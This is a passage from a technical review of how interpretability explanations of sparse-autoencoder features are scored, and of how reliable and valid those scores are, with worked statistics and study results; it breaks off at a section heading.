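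Paulo and Belrose also used the test to study whether a feature's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. All five passages activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different strength group. Llama 3.1 70B found 51% of the intruders when picking one very weak activation among four very strong ones. With one strong activation among four weak ones, it found about 13%, which is worse than chance. If every feature had one meaning and were either on or off, both figures should be close to 20%.

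### Embedding whole passages

Intruder detection still requires a powerful language model. To use less compute, Paulo and Belrose tried example embedding scoring, which turns each passage into a vector with a model of only 22 million parameters. For an active passage, they subtract its average cosine similarity to inactive passages from its average similarity to other active ones. They do the reverse for an inactive passage and combine many of these differences into a score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

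The score correlated at only 0.48 with human intruder detection. Paulo and Belrose think this is mainly because the embedding represents the whole passage and largely does not reflect which tokens activated the feature. For example, passages that activate a feature for the word "the" could be about anything, so their embeddings would be no more similar to one another than to those of other passages.

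This result is limited evidence about EmbCos, which compares the activating tokens themselves. A feature that fires on "the" and "The" would probably have a high EmbCos and a low example embedding score. EmbCos can fail in the opposite way, because it gives little weight to the surrounding text. The 0.48 does show that embedding similarity can be a poor substitute for human judgement, so token-level coherence needs its own comparison with human ratings.

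### Tests that a rater can pass without the description

A high score is evidence for a description only if the rater needed the description to get it. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that many test sets contain patterns that give away the answers. One set comes from Neuronpedia, a public website with descriptions and scores for SAE features. Its fuzzing tests for 500 random GPT-2 features have 20 active and 5 inactive passages each. The active passages are 17 tokens long and cut so that the strongest activation is usually in the middle.

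A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is highlighted had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, even though it uses neither the description nor the text. The language-model raters whose answers Neuronpedia had stored had a balanced accuracy of 0.838.

Neuronpedia does not store the highlights, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software's code. If the highlights in inactive passages were in truly random positions, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, and its advantage over the raters would no longer be statistically significant. But another rule only counts the highlights, so it does not depend on their positions, and it scored 0.969. The software highlighted an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive passages and 1.9 in active ones.

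If a pattern occurs in a share p of active passages and a share q of inactive ones, answering "yes" whenever it occurs gives a balanced accuracy of ½(p + 1 − q). This is 0.5 when the pattern is equally common in both groups. In the current version of delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, every inactive passage has a highlight at one fixed position, but only 4.3% of active passages do. Answering "yes" when that position has no highlight therefore gives ½(0.957 + 1 − 0), or about 0.98.

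Simulation scores have a related weakness, because a rater can do well just by telling active passages from inactive ones. Suppose one passage has activations of 4 and 0, and another has 0 and 0. Predicting 1 for both tokens of the first passage and 0 for both tokens of the second gives a correlation of 0.58, even though these predictions don't show which token activated the neuron. Chen examined 400 of the neurons that Bills and colleagues had scored in GPT-2 XL, where GPT-4's average score was 0.160. Predicting each passage's true average activation for all its tokens would have scored 0.288.

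None of this shows that the raters cheated. For each rater, only 16 of the items Chen checked had a middle-token highlight that pointed to the wrong answer, and the raters rarely chose that answer. It is still unclear whether they used the number of highlights.

The patterns may not change which features look best, either. Chen scored 49 features with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, on both Neuronpedia's passages and new ones cut at random positions. The average simulation score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the two rankings correlated at 0.73. The new passages were also longer and included more inactive text, so the position of the peak does not explain the whole fall.

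The new passages provide better evidence that a rater can use a description. When Chen swapped the descriptions between features, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.194 to 0.019. Anyone who reports a description-based score should include this swapped control and the score of the best rule that ignores the description. Cutting passages at random positions removes the middle-token pattern. For fuzzing, Chen proposes giving inactive passages the same distribution of highlights as active ones, but has not tested this.

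### Tracing a low score to its cause

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a system to help researchers find out whether the SAE or the explainer is responsible for a failure. For each feature, it shows activating passages, descriptions from three language models, and the fuzzing, detection and embedding scores of each description. The researcher then sorts the feature into one of five categories:

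| Category | Source of the problem |
|---|---|
| Well explained | None |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a shared form, such as a prefix |
| Missed context | The descriptions omit a shared topic or tone |
| Noisy activation | The SAE feature has no coherent pattern |
| Incoherent splitting | Two SAE features divide one concept arbitrarily |

Scoring features individually is not enough. For example, one feature fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another fires only on "state". Each has an accurate description, but only a comparison shows that the first leaves out "state" for no apparent reason.

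Three experts each spent about two hours on an SAE with 16,384 features. They labelled a small number of features by hand, and a classifier extended their labels to the rest. Kim, Lee and colleagues compared the results with reference labels for 233 features using macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms in each category and weights all categories equally. A set of rules based on the automatic scores reached 0.36, the individual experts 0.37 to 0.41, and the three experts together 0.62.

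The rules were worst at recognising noisy features, identifying only 10% and classifying 58% as well explained. The experts identified 67% to 87% of these features. An acceptable score is therefore poor evidence that a feature has a coherent pattern, at least with the system's default cutoffs.

The case for human review is weaker than it looks from these figures. One author produced the reference labels after consulting a language model's reasoning, so they are only another opinion. The improvement from combining experts also came mostly from replacing the classifier's guesses with labels made by hand. The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. People should probably label the most important features by hand rather than rely on a classifier to extend a few judgements to thousands of features.

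They should also look at the passages before reading any description. One expert who read the descriptions first later changed three labels to "well explained", which Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute to anchoring, the tendency to stick to a first impression.

### Whether explanations help to predict the model

A readable concept may still do little to help someone predict what a model will do. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a language model in the role of the user. The user model is first given a description of a classification task and the concepts most important for each class. It is then given examples with the classifier's answers and the concepts behind them. Finally, it predicts the classifier's answers on new texts without explanations, which would give the answers away. The score is the share of correct predictions.

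The method covers the choice of concepts, their stated importance and the words used to present them. Running 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini cost about 7 dollars.

However, the user model may solve the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on a set of texts, half of which the classifier had labelled correctly. On several datasets, a user model that saw only the task and the class names scored above 0.7. Always giving the correct answer would score 0.5, so the user model must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier. Explanations improved the score only slightly for three of the four user models and did not help the fourth.

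As a result, good and bad concepts can get the same score. In one test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's concept for dentists included "D.D.S." and "teeth", and another's included "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both methods scored 0.712. The explanations made more difference on a harder task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

The original study tried to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". But then an explanation can score well just by revealing what the labels stand for. When Poché and colleagues used the class names as concepts, the names scored higher than every real method, even though they give no information about how the classifier works.

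ConSim is therefore better for testing whether a complete explanation is useful than for scoring the readability of single concepts. The result to report is the improvement over the same test without explanations, preferably measured on texts where the classifier makes mistakes.

### Cost and choice of method

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, at 2024 prices:

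| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The faster form of simulation requires the probabilities that the rater assigns to tokens in its prompt, which providers of the leading closed models do not share. Li and colleagues estimate that simulation costs about $1 per concept, between the two token-by-token estimates of $0.19 and $2.19. At that price, simulating all 34 million features of Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE would cost $34 million, while fuzzing them with Llama would cost about $230,000. Prices have since fallen for some methods. Chen calculates that detection with Jev costs $58 per 100,000 features.

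EmbCos needs no rater. Once the top tokens are known, it takes only a few dozen similarity calculations per concept. The same tokens also always give the same score, whereas a language model's answers can vary between runs. EmbCos is therefore the sensible choice for screening every concept in a large SAE or checking progress during training.

Intruder detection is better when the pattern may be in grammar or context, or when weaker activations matter. It makes sense to run it on a random sample of concepts, using the same rater for every method. Detection and fuzzing are the right tests when people will rely on the descriptions themselves, for example to search for features related to deception. Simulation is expensive and hard to justify unless activation strength matters.

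Comparisons of explanation methods benefit from using both EmbCos and intruder detection on the same sample, because the two measures fail in different ways. A concept with a low EmbCos that raters still recognise may follow a grammatical rule. If the EmbCos is high but raters cannot find the intruder, the concept may be coherent only at its strongest activations. Reading a few dozen of the concepts on which the two scores disagree most would show which of these reasons applies.

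## Testing whether a score is reliable

A score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives about the same result. In measurement theory, which psychologists developed for exams and personality tests, every observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E. The true score is the average observed score over endless repetitions. Suppose an SAE feature's true EmbCos is 0.40. A researcher might get 0.43 on one sample of text, an error of 0.03, and 0.38 on another, an error of −0.02.

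Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences between true scores:

reliability = σ_T² / σ_X² = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²)

We can estimate the ratio by measuring the same concepts twice, even though we can't observe T. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, the two sets of scores share only T, so their covariance is σ_T². Dividing that by the variance of the scores gives the correlation between the two sets, so this correlation equals the reliability.

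An error that recurs in every measurement becomes part of the true score, so it doesn't lower reliability. For example, counting the letters in a concept's top token would be a perfectly reliable measure, but it has nothing to do with readability.

Reliability also depends on which concepts are in the sample. Suppose the error variance is 1, and the true scores have a variance of 3 among neurons and 3 among SAE features. The reliability within each group is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If the SAE features score 4 points higher on average, pooling equal numbers of both raises the true variance from 3 to 7. The reliability rises to 7/(7 + 1), or about 0.88, although the individual scores are no more accurate.

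### Three ways to repeat a measurement

Li and colleagues use three tests, which detect different kinds of error. For test-retest reliability, they compute the same measure twice for every concept and take the Pearson correlation between the two sets of results. This detects randomness in the calculation itself.

Subset consistency shows how much a score depends on the choice of text. Researchers split the text into J subsets, score every concept on each subset, and compute Cronbach's alpha:

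α = J/(J − 1) × (σ²_all − Σⱼ σ²ⱼ) / σ²_all

Here σ²ⱼ is the variance of the scores on subset j, and σ²_all is the variance of each concept's total over all subsets. Take four concepts and two subsets:

| | A | B | C | D | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Subset 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

If the scores on the two subsets were uncorrelated, the variance of the totals would be 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.5, and alpha would be 0. The actual variance is 4, because concepts that score high on one subset tend to score high on the other. Alpha is therefore 2 × (4 − 2.5)/4 = 0.75.

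More text makes the total more reliable, because random errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability with n times as much data:

new reliability = nα / (1 + (n − 1)α)

With three times the data, the example gives 3 × 0.75 / (1 + 2 × 0.75) = 0.90. With half the data, which is one subset, the formula gives 0.60, the correlation between the two subsets.

The remaining test, inter-rater reliability, is for human judgements. Li and colleagues measure it with Kendall's τ, which compares how two raters order each pair of concepts:

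τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If the two rows of the table came from two raters, the raters would order A and B differently, and also C and D, but would agree on the order of the other four pairs. That gives τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33, while the Pearson correlation is 0.60. A given value of τ usually reflects closer agreement than the same value of Pearson's correlation, so a cutoff for one does not apply to the other.

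### Which measures passed

Li and colleagues drew their 100 neurons and 100 SAE features at random from the third of the six layers in Pythia-70M. They divided 327,680 tokens of text from the Pile into ten batches of 256 samples and scored each concept on every batch. A measure had to reach 0.9 on both test-retest reliability and subset consistency.

The cutoff comes from Nunnally and Bernstein's textbook *Psychometric Theory* (1994), which recommends it for important decisions about individual people and accepts lower values in early research. It makes sense for choosing individual features to rely on, but it is stricter than necessary for comparing the averages of two large groups, where random errors mostly cancel.

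Ten of the 14 measures passed. The four that failed were LLM-Score, GRAD-Loss, IN-UCI and IN-UMass.

Li and colleagues ran simulation scoring with GPT-4 Turbo and called it LLM-Score. It failed the retest, probably because a language model's output is partly random, as they suggest. Always using the most probable token would remove most of this randomness. The score would then pass a retest on the same passages, but it would still depend just as much on which passages the researcher picked.

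GRAD-Loss failed on subset consistency. Li and colleagues suspect "the coupling of gradient and loss during training" but do not elaborate. For neurons, the problem may come from weighting each slope by the neuron's activation. The sum of these weighted slopes measures how the loss would change if all the neuron's activations were scaled slightly by the same factor. Scaling the weights that carry the neuron's output to the rest of the model would have the same effect. Training adjusts those weights until small changes no longer reduce the loss, so the sum should be close to zero for every neuron on text like the training data. If the true scores barely differ between neurons, most of the variance in the measured scores is error. ABL-Loss does not have this problem, because removing a concept is a large change.

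IN-UCI and IN-UMass also failed on subset consistency. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences in the word sequences that concepts respond to, but too little data is probably a bigger reason. Unrelated words rarely appear together even in all ten batches combined, so a single chance co-occurrence can sharply change a score within one batch.

The ten successful measures are all deterministic, so the same tokens and weights always give the same score. Retesting them on the same text therefore gives a correlation of 1, as it would for the letter count. Only subset consistency provides evidence that these measures are reliable.

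Even that evidence is weaker than it looks, because the alpha of 0.9 is for all ten batches together. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it corresponds to a reliability of only 0.47 for one batch, so someone who copies the method with 256 samples should not expect the same reliability. Pooling neurons and SAE features can also raise alpha, as in the example above, so a measure that passes may still rank the features of a single SAE poorly.

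For coherence scores, alpha describes the reliability of the sum or average of ten batch scores. A user would normally pool the text and take the ten strongest tokens overall, and we cannot infer the reliability of that list from alpha. The problem is worse for rare concepts, because a concept must fire on about 0.03% of a batch's 32,768 tokens to produce ten active tokens.

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on the first and fifth layers of Pythia-70M and the sixth layer of GPT-2 small, and got similar results. Subset consistency was slightly better in deeper layers, possibly because the model has discarded more irrelevant information by then. All these models are small, with at most 124 million parameters.

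### How well human raters agree

For the human study, three people from Li and colleagues' institution rated all 200 concepts without knowing which method had produced them. For each concept, they saw its activations in ten passages of 64 tokens, the 20 tokens that most influenced its activation, and the 20 output tokens it promoted most. They rated the input and output sides separately, from 1 to 5. Their pay depended on how many concepts they rated, which could reward speed as easily as the care Li and colleagues intended to encourage.

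| Kendall's τ | Input side | Output side |
|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Raters 1 and 3 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Raters 2 and 3 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

This is good agreement for τ. But the figures cannot come from the formula Li and colleagues print, because it counts a tied pair as neither agreement nor disagreement. With 200 concepts and five possible ratings, at least 19.6% of pairs are tied, so even identical ratings would give a τ of no more than 0.80. They probably used a version that corrects for ties, which is the default in scipy, their statistics library.

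Agreement between three people from one institution may overstate how well a wider group would agree. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports similar agreement within another narrow group, two SAE researchers, whose plausibility ratings for interpretations of 40 features had a rank correlation of 0.865. When they classified how a feature's input pattern relates to its output pattern, they chose the same one of three labels only 70% of the time.

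A larger group was much less reliable in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), where nine people rated explanations of networks that are not language models. For one of the two systems, the reliability of a single rater was between 0.04 and 0.11, depending on the question. Averaging all nine raters raised it to between 0.27 and 0.52, about what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

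The paper attributes the low values to experts and non-experts using the scale differently, and points out that at least 75% of ratings were within one point of each other. But raters who chose at random between 3 and 4 would always be within one point, so close ratings on a short scale are poor evidence that people can tell good explanations from bad ones.

### A coefficient that also counts shifts

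The reliability figures for the nine raters are intraclass correlations (ICC), which measure how much of the variance comes from stable differences between the things being rated:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

For concepts, σ²_between is the variance of their underlying scores, and σ²_within is the variance of one concept's scores across repetitions. In the four-concept example, each concept's two scores differ by 1, so σ²_within is 0.5. The concept averages are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5, with a sample variance of 1.33. Noise accounts for 0.25 of that variance, which is half of σ²_within, so σ²_between is 1.33 − 0.25 = 1.08. The ICC is 1.08/(1.08 + 0.5) = 0.68.

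Adding 2 to every score on the second subset leaves the correlation at 0.60 and alpha at 0.75, because neither depends on a subset's average score. But the within-concept variance rises to 2.5, σ²_between falls to 0.08, and the ICC drops to 0.03. A larger shift would make the ICC negative. A low ICC can therefore mean either that the ranking of concepts changes between repetitions or that all the scores shift together.

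Some versions of the ICC ignore such shifts. These versions are suitable when one research group scores both SAEs on the same text, because a shift that affects both equally doesn't affect the comparison. If two groups score different SAEs on different text, a shift can make one SAE look better, so the comparison needs a version that counts shifts.

### How much language-model scores depend on the pipeline

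*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reliability test so far. The test scored SAE features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, with a target of about 250 active features in each experiment. Purity is high if the passages that activate a feature most strongly are also the ones that a language model labels as expressing the feature's description.

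They changed one part of the process at a time:

- The corpus was the Pile, ordinary web text (C4), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub.
- The draw was a random choice of ten passages from the 100 that activated the feature most. They made five draws.
- The explainer, the model that writes the description, was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- The wording was the original description or one of three paraphrases.

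Gemini Flash gave all the ratings. The table lists the ICC for Pythia-160M first, then for Apertus-8B. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
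| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

A low value for the corpus is not necessarily a fault, since a feature may really be easier to recognise in code than in an encyclopaedia. But the top-ranked features for simulation also changed between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. Every value in the row for the draw is poor, although the draw should not matter at all.

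A feature's simulation score can vary widely even when its description barely changes. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking that descriptions stay similar therefore doesn't show that the scores are stable.

Van der Ben and colleagues interpret the negative values for simulation as rankings that are less consistent than chance. Their own averages suggest that a shift is part of the reason:

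| Average simulation score | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

With more than 150 features per model, independent random draws should change the average by only a few hundredths. These averages differ by up to 0.65 and follow the same pattern in two unrelated models, so something about each draw must affect all features alike. For example, the software may have used the same random seed for every feature and picked passages of the same ranks in the same order. If the rater tended to give higher numbers to earlier passages, that would then raise or lower all the scores together.

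The reported averages and spreads imply that even an ICC that ignores the shift would be only about 0.1 for Pythia and lower for Apertus. The rankings themselves are therefore unstable, and the overlap between the top features confirms this.

Van der Ben and colleagues measure that overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. They divide this by the value expected by chance to get the "lift". For simulation, the lift between draws was 0.82 for the ten best Pythia features and 0.97 for the ten best Apertus features, so the lists overlapped no more than random ones would. On average, two draws had fewer than one top-ten feature in common. When only the wording changed, the lift for detection on Pythia was 42.87, which corresponds to nine out of ten features in common.

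Average scores can be stable even when feature rankings are not. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws, but pairs of top-ten lists shared fewer than one feature on average. The rankings are unstable because each feature's score depends on only 20 yes-or-no answers. One different answer changes the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation between features. A longer test would probably give more reliable rankings.

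Van der Ben and colleagues show that their version of fuzzing is unreliable, but this may not be true of other versions, which need their own tests. The average score in their test was between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above the chance level of 0.5, and a rater that is close to guessing cannot produce a reliable ranking. Raters on Neuronpedia reached 0.838 on a similar scale.

### Pipeline choices against SAE design

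Researchers often use these scores to choose the best SAE design. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared the variance due to the four pipeline choices with the variance between three designs. The percentages here are from their appendix and differ somewhat from those in their main text. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% of the variance from these sources, the corpus for 38% and the SAE design for 2%. The design had its largest share, 15%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 46% and the draw for 17%.

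The comparison favors the pipeline, because the pipeline combines four sources of variance and the design is a single source. The corpus share depends on how much the chosen corpora differ, and including computer code probably raises that share. The percentages also exclude differences between individual features, so they do not show how much of the total variance any source explains.

The main conclusion still holds despite these objections, at least for simulation. The largest difference in average score between two designs on Pythia was 0.15, compared with 0.65 between two draws. If two papers use different passages, a difference of 0.15 between their SAEs' scores means very little. A comparison within one paper is safer if both SAEs are evaluated the same way, although the passages still differ because each feature has its own.

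Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check to run before interpreting any scores. The check repeats the evaluation while changing one factor, by default the draw. To pass, the ICC should be at least 0.5 and the lift for the top features at least 2. They describe passing as a minimum requirement for comparing scores, not a guarantee that the scores measure interpretability.

The threshold for the ICC is reasonable if researchers average over several draws. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a score with a reliability of 0.5 on one draw reaches 0.9 when averaged over nine. The threshold for the lift is too low for selecting individual features. With 250 features, two random top-ten lists share 0.4 features on average, so a lift of 2 means an average overlap of about 0.8 features. A method could pass even if nine of its ten best features usually changed between draws.

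The check also needs to vary the rater, which van der Ben and colleagues kept fixed. *C²R* (2026), a study of SAE training, replaced GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5, and the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the SAE method. Closely related raters therefore agree fairly well, but this does not show that raters from different companies would.

### Tests of coherence and perturbation scores

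Li and colleagues' subset test appears to be the only one of its kind for coherence scores. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether EmbCos ranks a large SAE's features similarly on a new sample of text, even though such a test would take little compute.

Perturbation scores have received more attention. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) applies generalizability theory, an extension of the true-score model to several sources of error, to the ablation of SAE features. Its coefficient estimates how well a ranking of features by their effect on the output would hold with a different SAE. The more a feature's relative effect changes between SAEs, the lower the coefficient. Computing it requires the same features to exist in every SAE, which ordinary training does not ensure, so researchers first have to match features across SAEs.

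Other tests concern circuits, which are sets of connected components that together perform a task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes repeating the search for a circuit on resampled data and measuring how much the resulting circuits overlap. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) split its prompts into random halves ten times and compared the 100 most important connections from each half. For Gemma-3-12B on open-ended judging tasks, the halves gave similar circuits with a faithfulness close to zero, which shows that a search can find the same components repeatedly even when they don't explain the model's behaviour.

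As with single SAE features, an average score can be reliable even when scores differ greatly between texts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a circuit's faithfulness can vary widely between prompts, even when researchers search for a separate circuit for each prompt. In one example, the error was 0.267 with 31 connections but rose to about 80 when the researchers added more.

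Some studies report only how much a score varies between runs. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), for example, uses the variance of each concept's importance score. This variance is hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores differ between concepts. A standard deviation of 0.1 between runs is small if the concepts' scores are spread widely between 0 and 1, but it makes the ranking unreliable if most scores are within 0.05 of one another. A reliability coefficient takes into account both the variation between runs and the differences between concepts.

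### A procedure for testing a score

The following procedure combines these methods and works for any score based on an activation function:

1. Draw about 200 concepts at random from each method and use the same concepts in every repetition. If the correlation between two repetitions is 0.90, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.87 to 0.92 with 200 concepts, but 0.82 to 0.95 with 40.
2. Split the text into at least ten batches, keeping each document within one batch. Score every concept on every batch and compute alpha separately for each explanation method. If α is below the target r, multiply the amount of text by r(1 − α)/(α(1 − r)). For an alpha of 0.75 and a target of 0.90, the factor is 3.
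3. For scores from a language model, make at least five draws of passages, with a different random seed for each feature. Compute one ICC that counts shifts and one that ignores them, and look at the average score for each draw. Van der Ben and colleagues needed about 6,000 language-model calls for this step on Pythia.
4. Change the other arbitrary choices one at a time. For a perturbation score, these include the replacement value and the token position. For a coherence score, they include the embedding model and the number of top tokens. For a model-rated score, they include the explainer and the rater.
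5. If the claim is about a training method rather than one trained SAE, repeat the training with several random seeds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting findings that hold for every seed separately from those that do not.
6. Estimate how large a difference could arise by chance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling its 200 test prompts twice, with replacement, and recording the difference in faithfulness. It repeats this 2,000 times and uses the 95th percentile as a noise floor. To compare average scores, resample the concepts of one method in the same way. A smaller difference between two methods may be only noise.
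7. If anyone will use the score to select features, count how many of the top ten remain in the top ten on new text or a new draw. Report this number directly, because a lift of 2 sounds better than one feature out of ten.
8. Publish the corpus, the number of passages and how they were chosen, the number of draws, the names and versions of the explainer and rater, and the reliability coefficients. Most of these items are on van der Ben and colleagues' reporting checklist, and without them nobody can tell whether scores from two papers are comparable.

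## Testing whether a score measures what it is meant to measure

The number of letters in a concept's top token is a perfectly reliable score, but it does not measure readability. Researchers therefore also need evidence of validity, which is how far a score measures the intended property. Li and colleagues look for three kinds of evidence:

- Concurrent validity is agreement with an accepted measure of the same property. For readability, they use human ratings.
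- Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same property, such as two faithfulness scores.
- Divergent validity, which psychologists usually call discriminant validity, is the absence of strong agreement between measures of different properties. If a faithfulness score closely followed a readability score, there would be reason to doubt that the two measure different things.

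Xiao, Zhang and colleagues had already applied measurement theory to metrics for generated text in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023).

### How well coherence scores match human ratings

Li and colleagues compared five automatic scores with three people's ratings of the input and output sides of 200 concepts. Each cell gives Kendall's τ, followed by the Pearson correlation.

| Automatic score | Human ratings, input side | Human ratings, output side |
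|---|---|---|
| LLM-Score | 0.54, 0.70 | 0.09, 0.12 |
| IN-EmbDist | 0.19, 0.27 | 0.12, 0.16 |
| IN-EmbCos | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.18, 0.18 |
| OUT-EmbDist | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.63, 0.73 |
| OUT-EmbCos | 0.17, 0.16 | 0.67, 0.75 |

EmbCos is a useful substitute for human ratings on both the input and output sides. On the output side, its τ of 0.67 is a little below the agreement between pairs of raters, which was 0.72 to 0.77. The gap is wider on the input side, where agreement between pairs of raters was 0.74 to 0.81.

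Li and colleagues also conclude that EmbCos matches human ratings better than LLM-Score, their version of simulation scoring. But the correlations are 0.56 and 0.54, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 200 concepts. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.49 to 0.62 for IN-EmbCos and 0.47 to 0.60 for LLM-Score. A real difference is easier to detect than these intervals suggest, because both scores use the same concepts and their errors partly cancel in the comparison. But even if the errors were correlated at 0.5, a gap would have to be about 0.065 to stand out from chance, and confirming a gap of 0.02 would take about 2,000 concepts. The order also depends on the choice of coefficient, since LLM-Score is ahead on the Pearson correlation. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that EmbCos does about as well as LLM-Score at a tiny fraction of the cost.

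The difference between IN-EmbCos and IN-EmbDist is far too large to be due to chance. IN-EmbDist predicts human ratings of the input side barely better than OUT-EmbCos, which never uses the input tokens. Li and colleagues count IN-EmbDist among the measures they validated, but these results are a good reason not to use it.

### What the raters saw

The human ratings are an imperfect standard. On the output side, the raters judged a list of the tokens a concept promotes most, and OUT-EmbCos measures the similarity of tokens chosen the same way. On the input side, the raters also saw whole passages, which EmbCos mostly doesn't use. This is probably part of why agreement is lower on the input side.

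*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a preprint on benchmarks for AI agents, points out that raters who all see the same distorted input can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. If a concept's strongest activations look coherent but its weaker ones don't, human raters and EmbCos may both give it a high score. Their scores would also correlate strongly, but that would only show that EmbCos can replace people who look at the same kind of evidence.

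Caban lists content validity as a separate requirement, meaning that a test should cover the whole property and not just the part that is easiest to score. Li and colleagues do not test for it. A better standard for readability would have people rate examples from the full range of activations, as Paulo and Belrose did for intruder detection. Paulo and Belrose's language-model rater reached a rank correlation of 0.85 with people on that task, compared with 0.70 for IN-EmbCos in Li and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different features and gave people different tasks.

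### Pooling neurons with SAE features

Half of the 200 concepts are neurons and half are SAE features, and the SAE features did better on average on every measure that Li and colleagues compared. This difference can make two scores correlate across all 200 concepts even if they are unrelated within each group.

Suppose two scores are uncorrelated within each group and each has a within-group standard deviation of 1, but SAE features average 1 point higher on both. The difference between the groups adds 0.25 to the variance of each score and 0.25 to their covariance, so the pooled correlation is 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. If SAE features averaged 2 points higher, the correlation would be 0.50.

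Pooling can also lower a correlation. If SAE features are 2 points higher on one score but no different on the other, a correlation of 0.50 within each group becomes 0.35 in the pooled sample. Without separate correlations for neurons and SAE features, readers cannot tell how much pooling changed the results in the table. Ranking the features of a single SAE requires the correlation among SAE features, which may not be 0.56.

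### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Two scores can also correlate weakly because they are noisy. Random errors increase the variance of each score, but they do not add to the covariance if they are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so noise pulls it towards zero. Since reliability is the share of a score's variance that comes from true differences, we can undo this effect:

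corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose a coherence score and human ratings have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, respectively, and an observed Pearson correlation of 0.68. The correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.68/√(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.68/0.85 = 0.80. With these reliabilities, the expected observed correlation would be at most 0.85, even if both scores measured the same property.

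The correction makes less difference for the actual IN-EmbCos, which has a subset consistency of 0.97. If the reliability of the human ratings is 0.9, the correlation rises only from 0.68 to 0.73. EmbCos and what the raters perceived would then share about 53% of their variance, leaving nearly half unexplained. More text would not reduce the unexplained part, which probably includes grammar, context and other patterns that token embeddings do not represent well.

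The correction could change the comparison with LLM-Score, which failed the retest. If LLM-Score's reliability were 0.8, its corrected correlation would be 0.70/√(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.82, well above that of IN-EmbCos. Averaging LLM-Score over several runs might therefore make it the better predictor of human ratings, though it would take even more computation.

A corrected correlation estimates how closely the underlying properties are related. The score itself is still noisy, so papers should report the observed correlation too. The reliability used in the formula must also reflect the relevant sources of error. A retest on the same passages leaves out the error from choosing passages, which van der Ben and colleagues found to be very large for simulation scores. The correction is useless when reliability is close to zero. For example, an observed correlation of 0.3 with reliabilities of 0.1 and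 0.8 would be corrected to 1.06, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

### The multitrait-multimethod table

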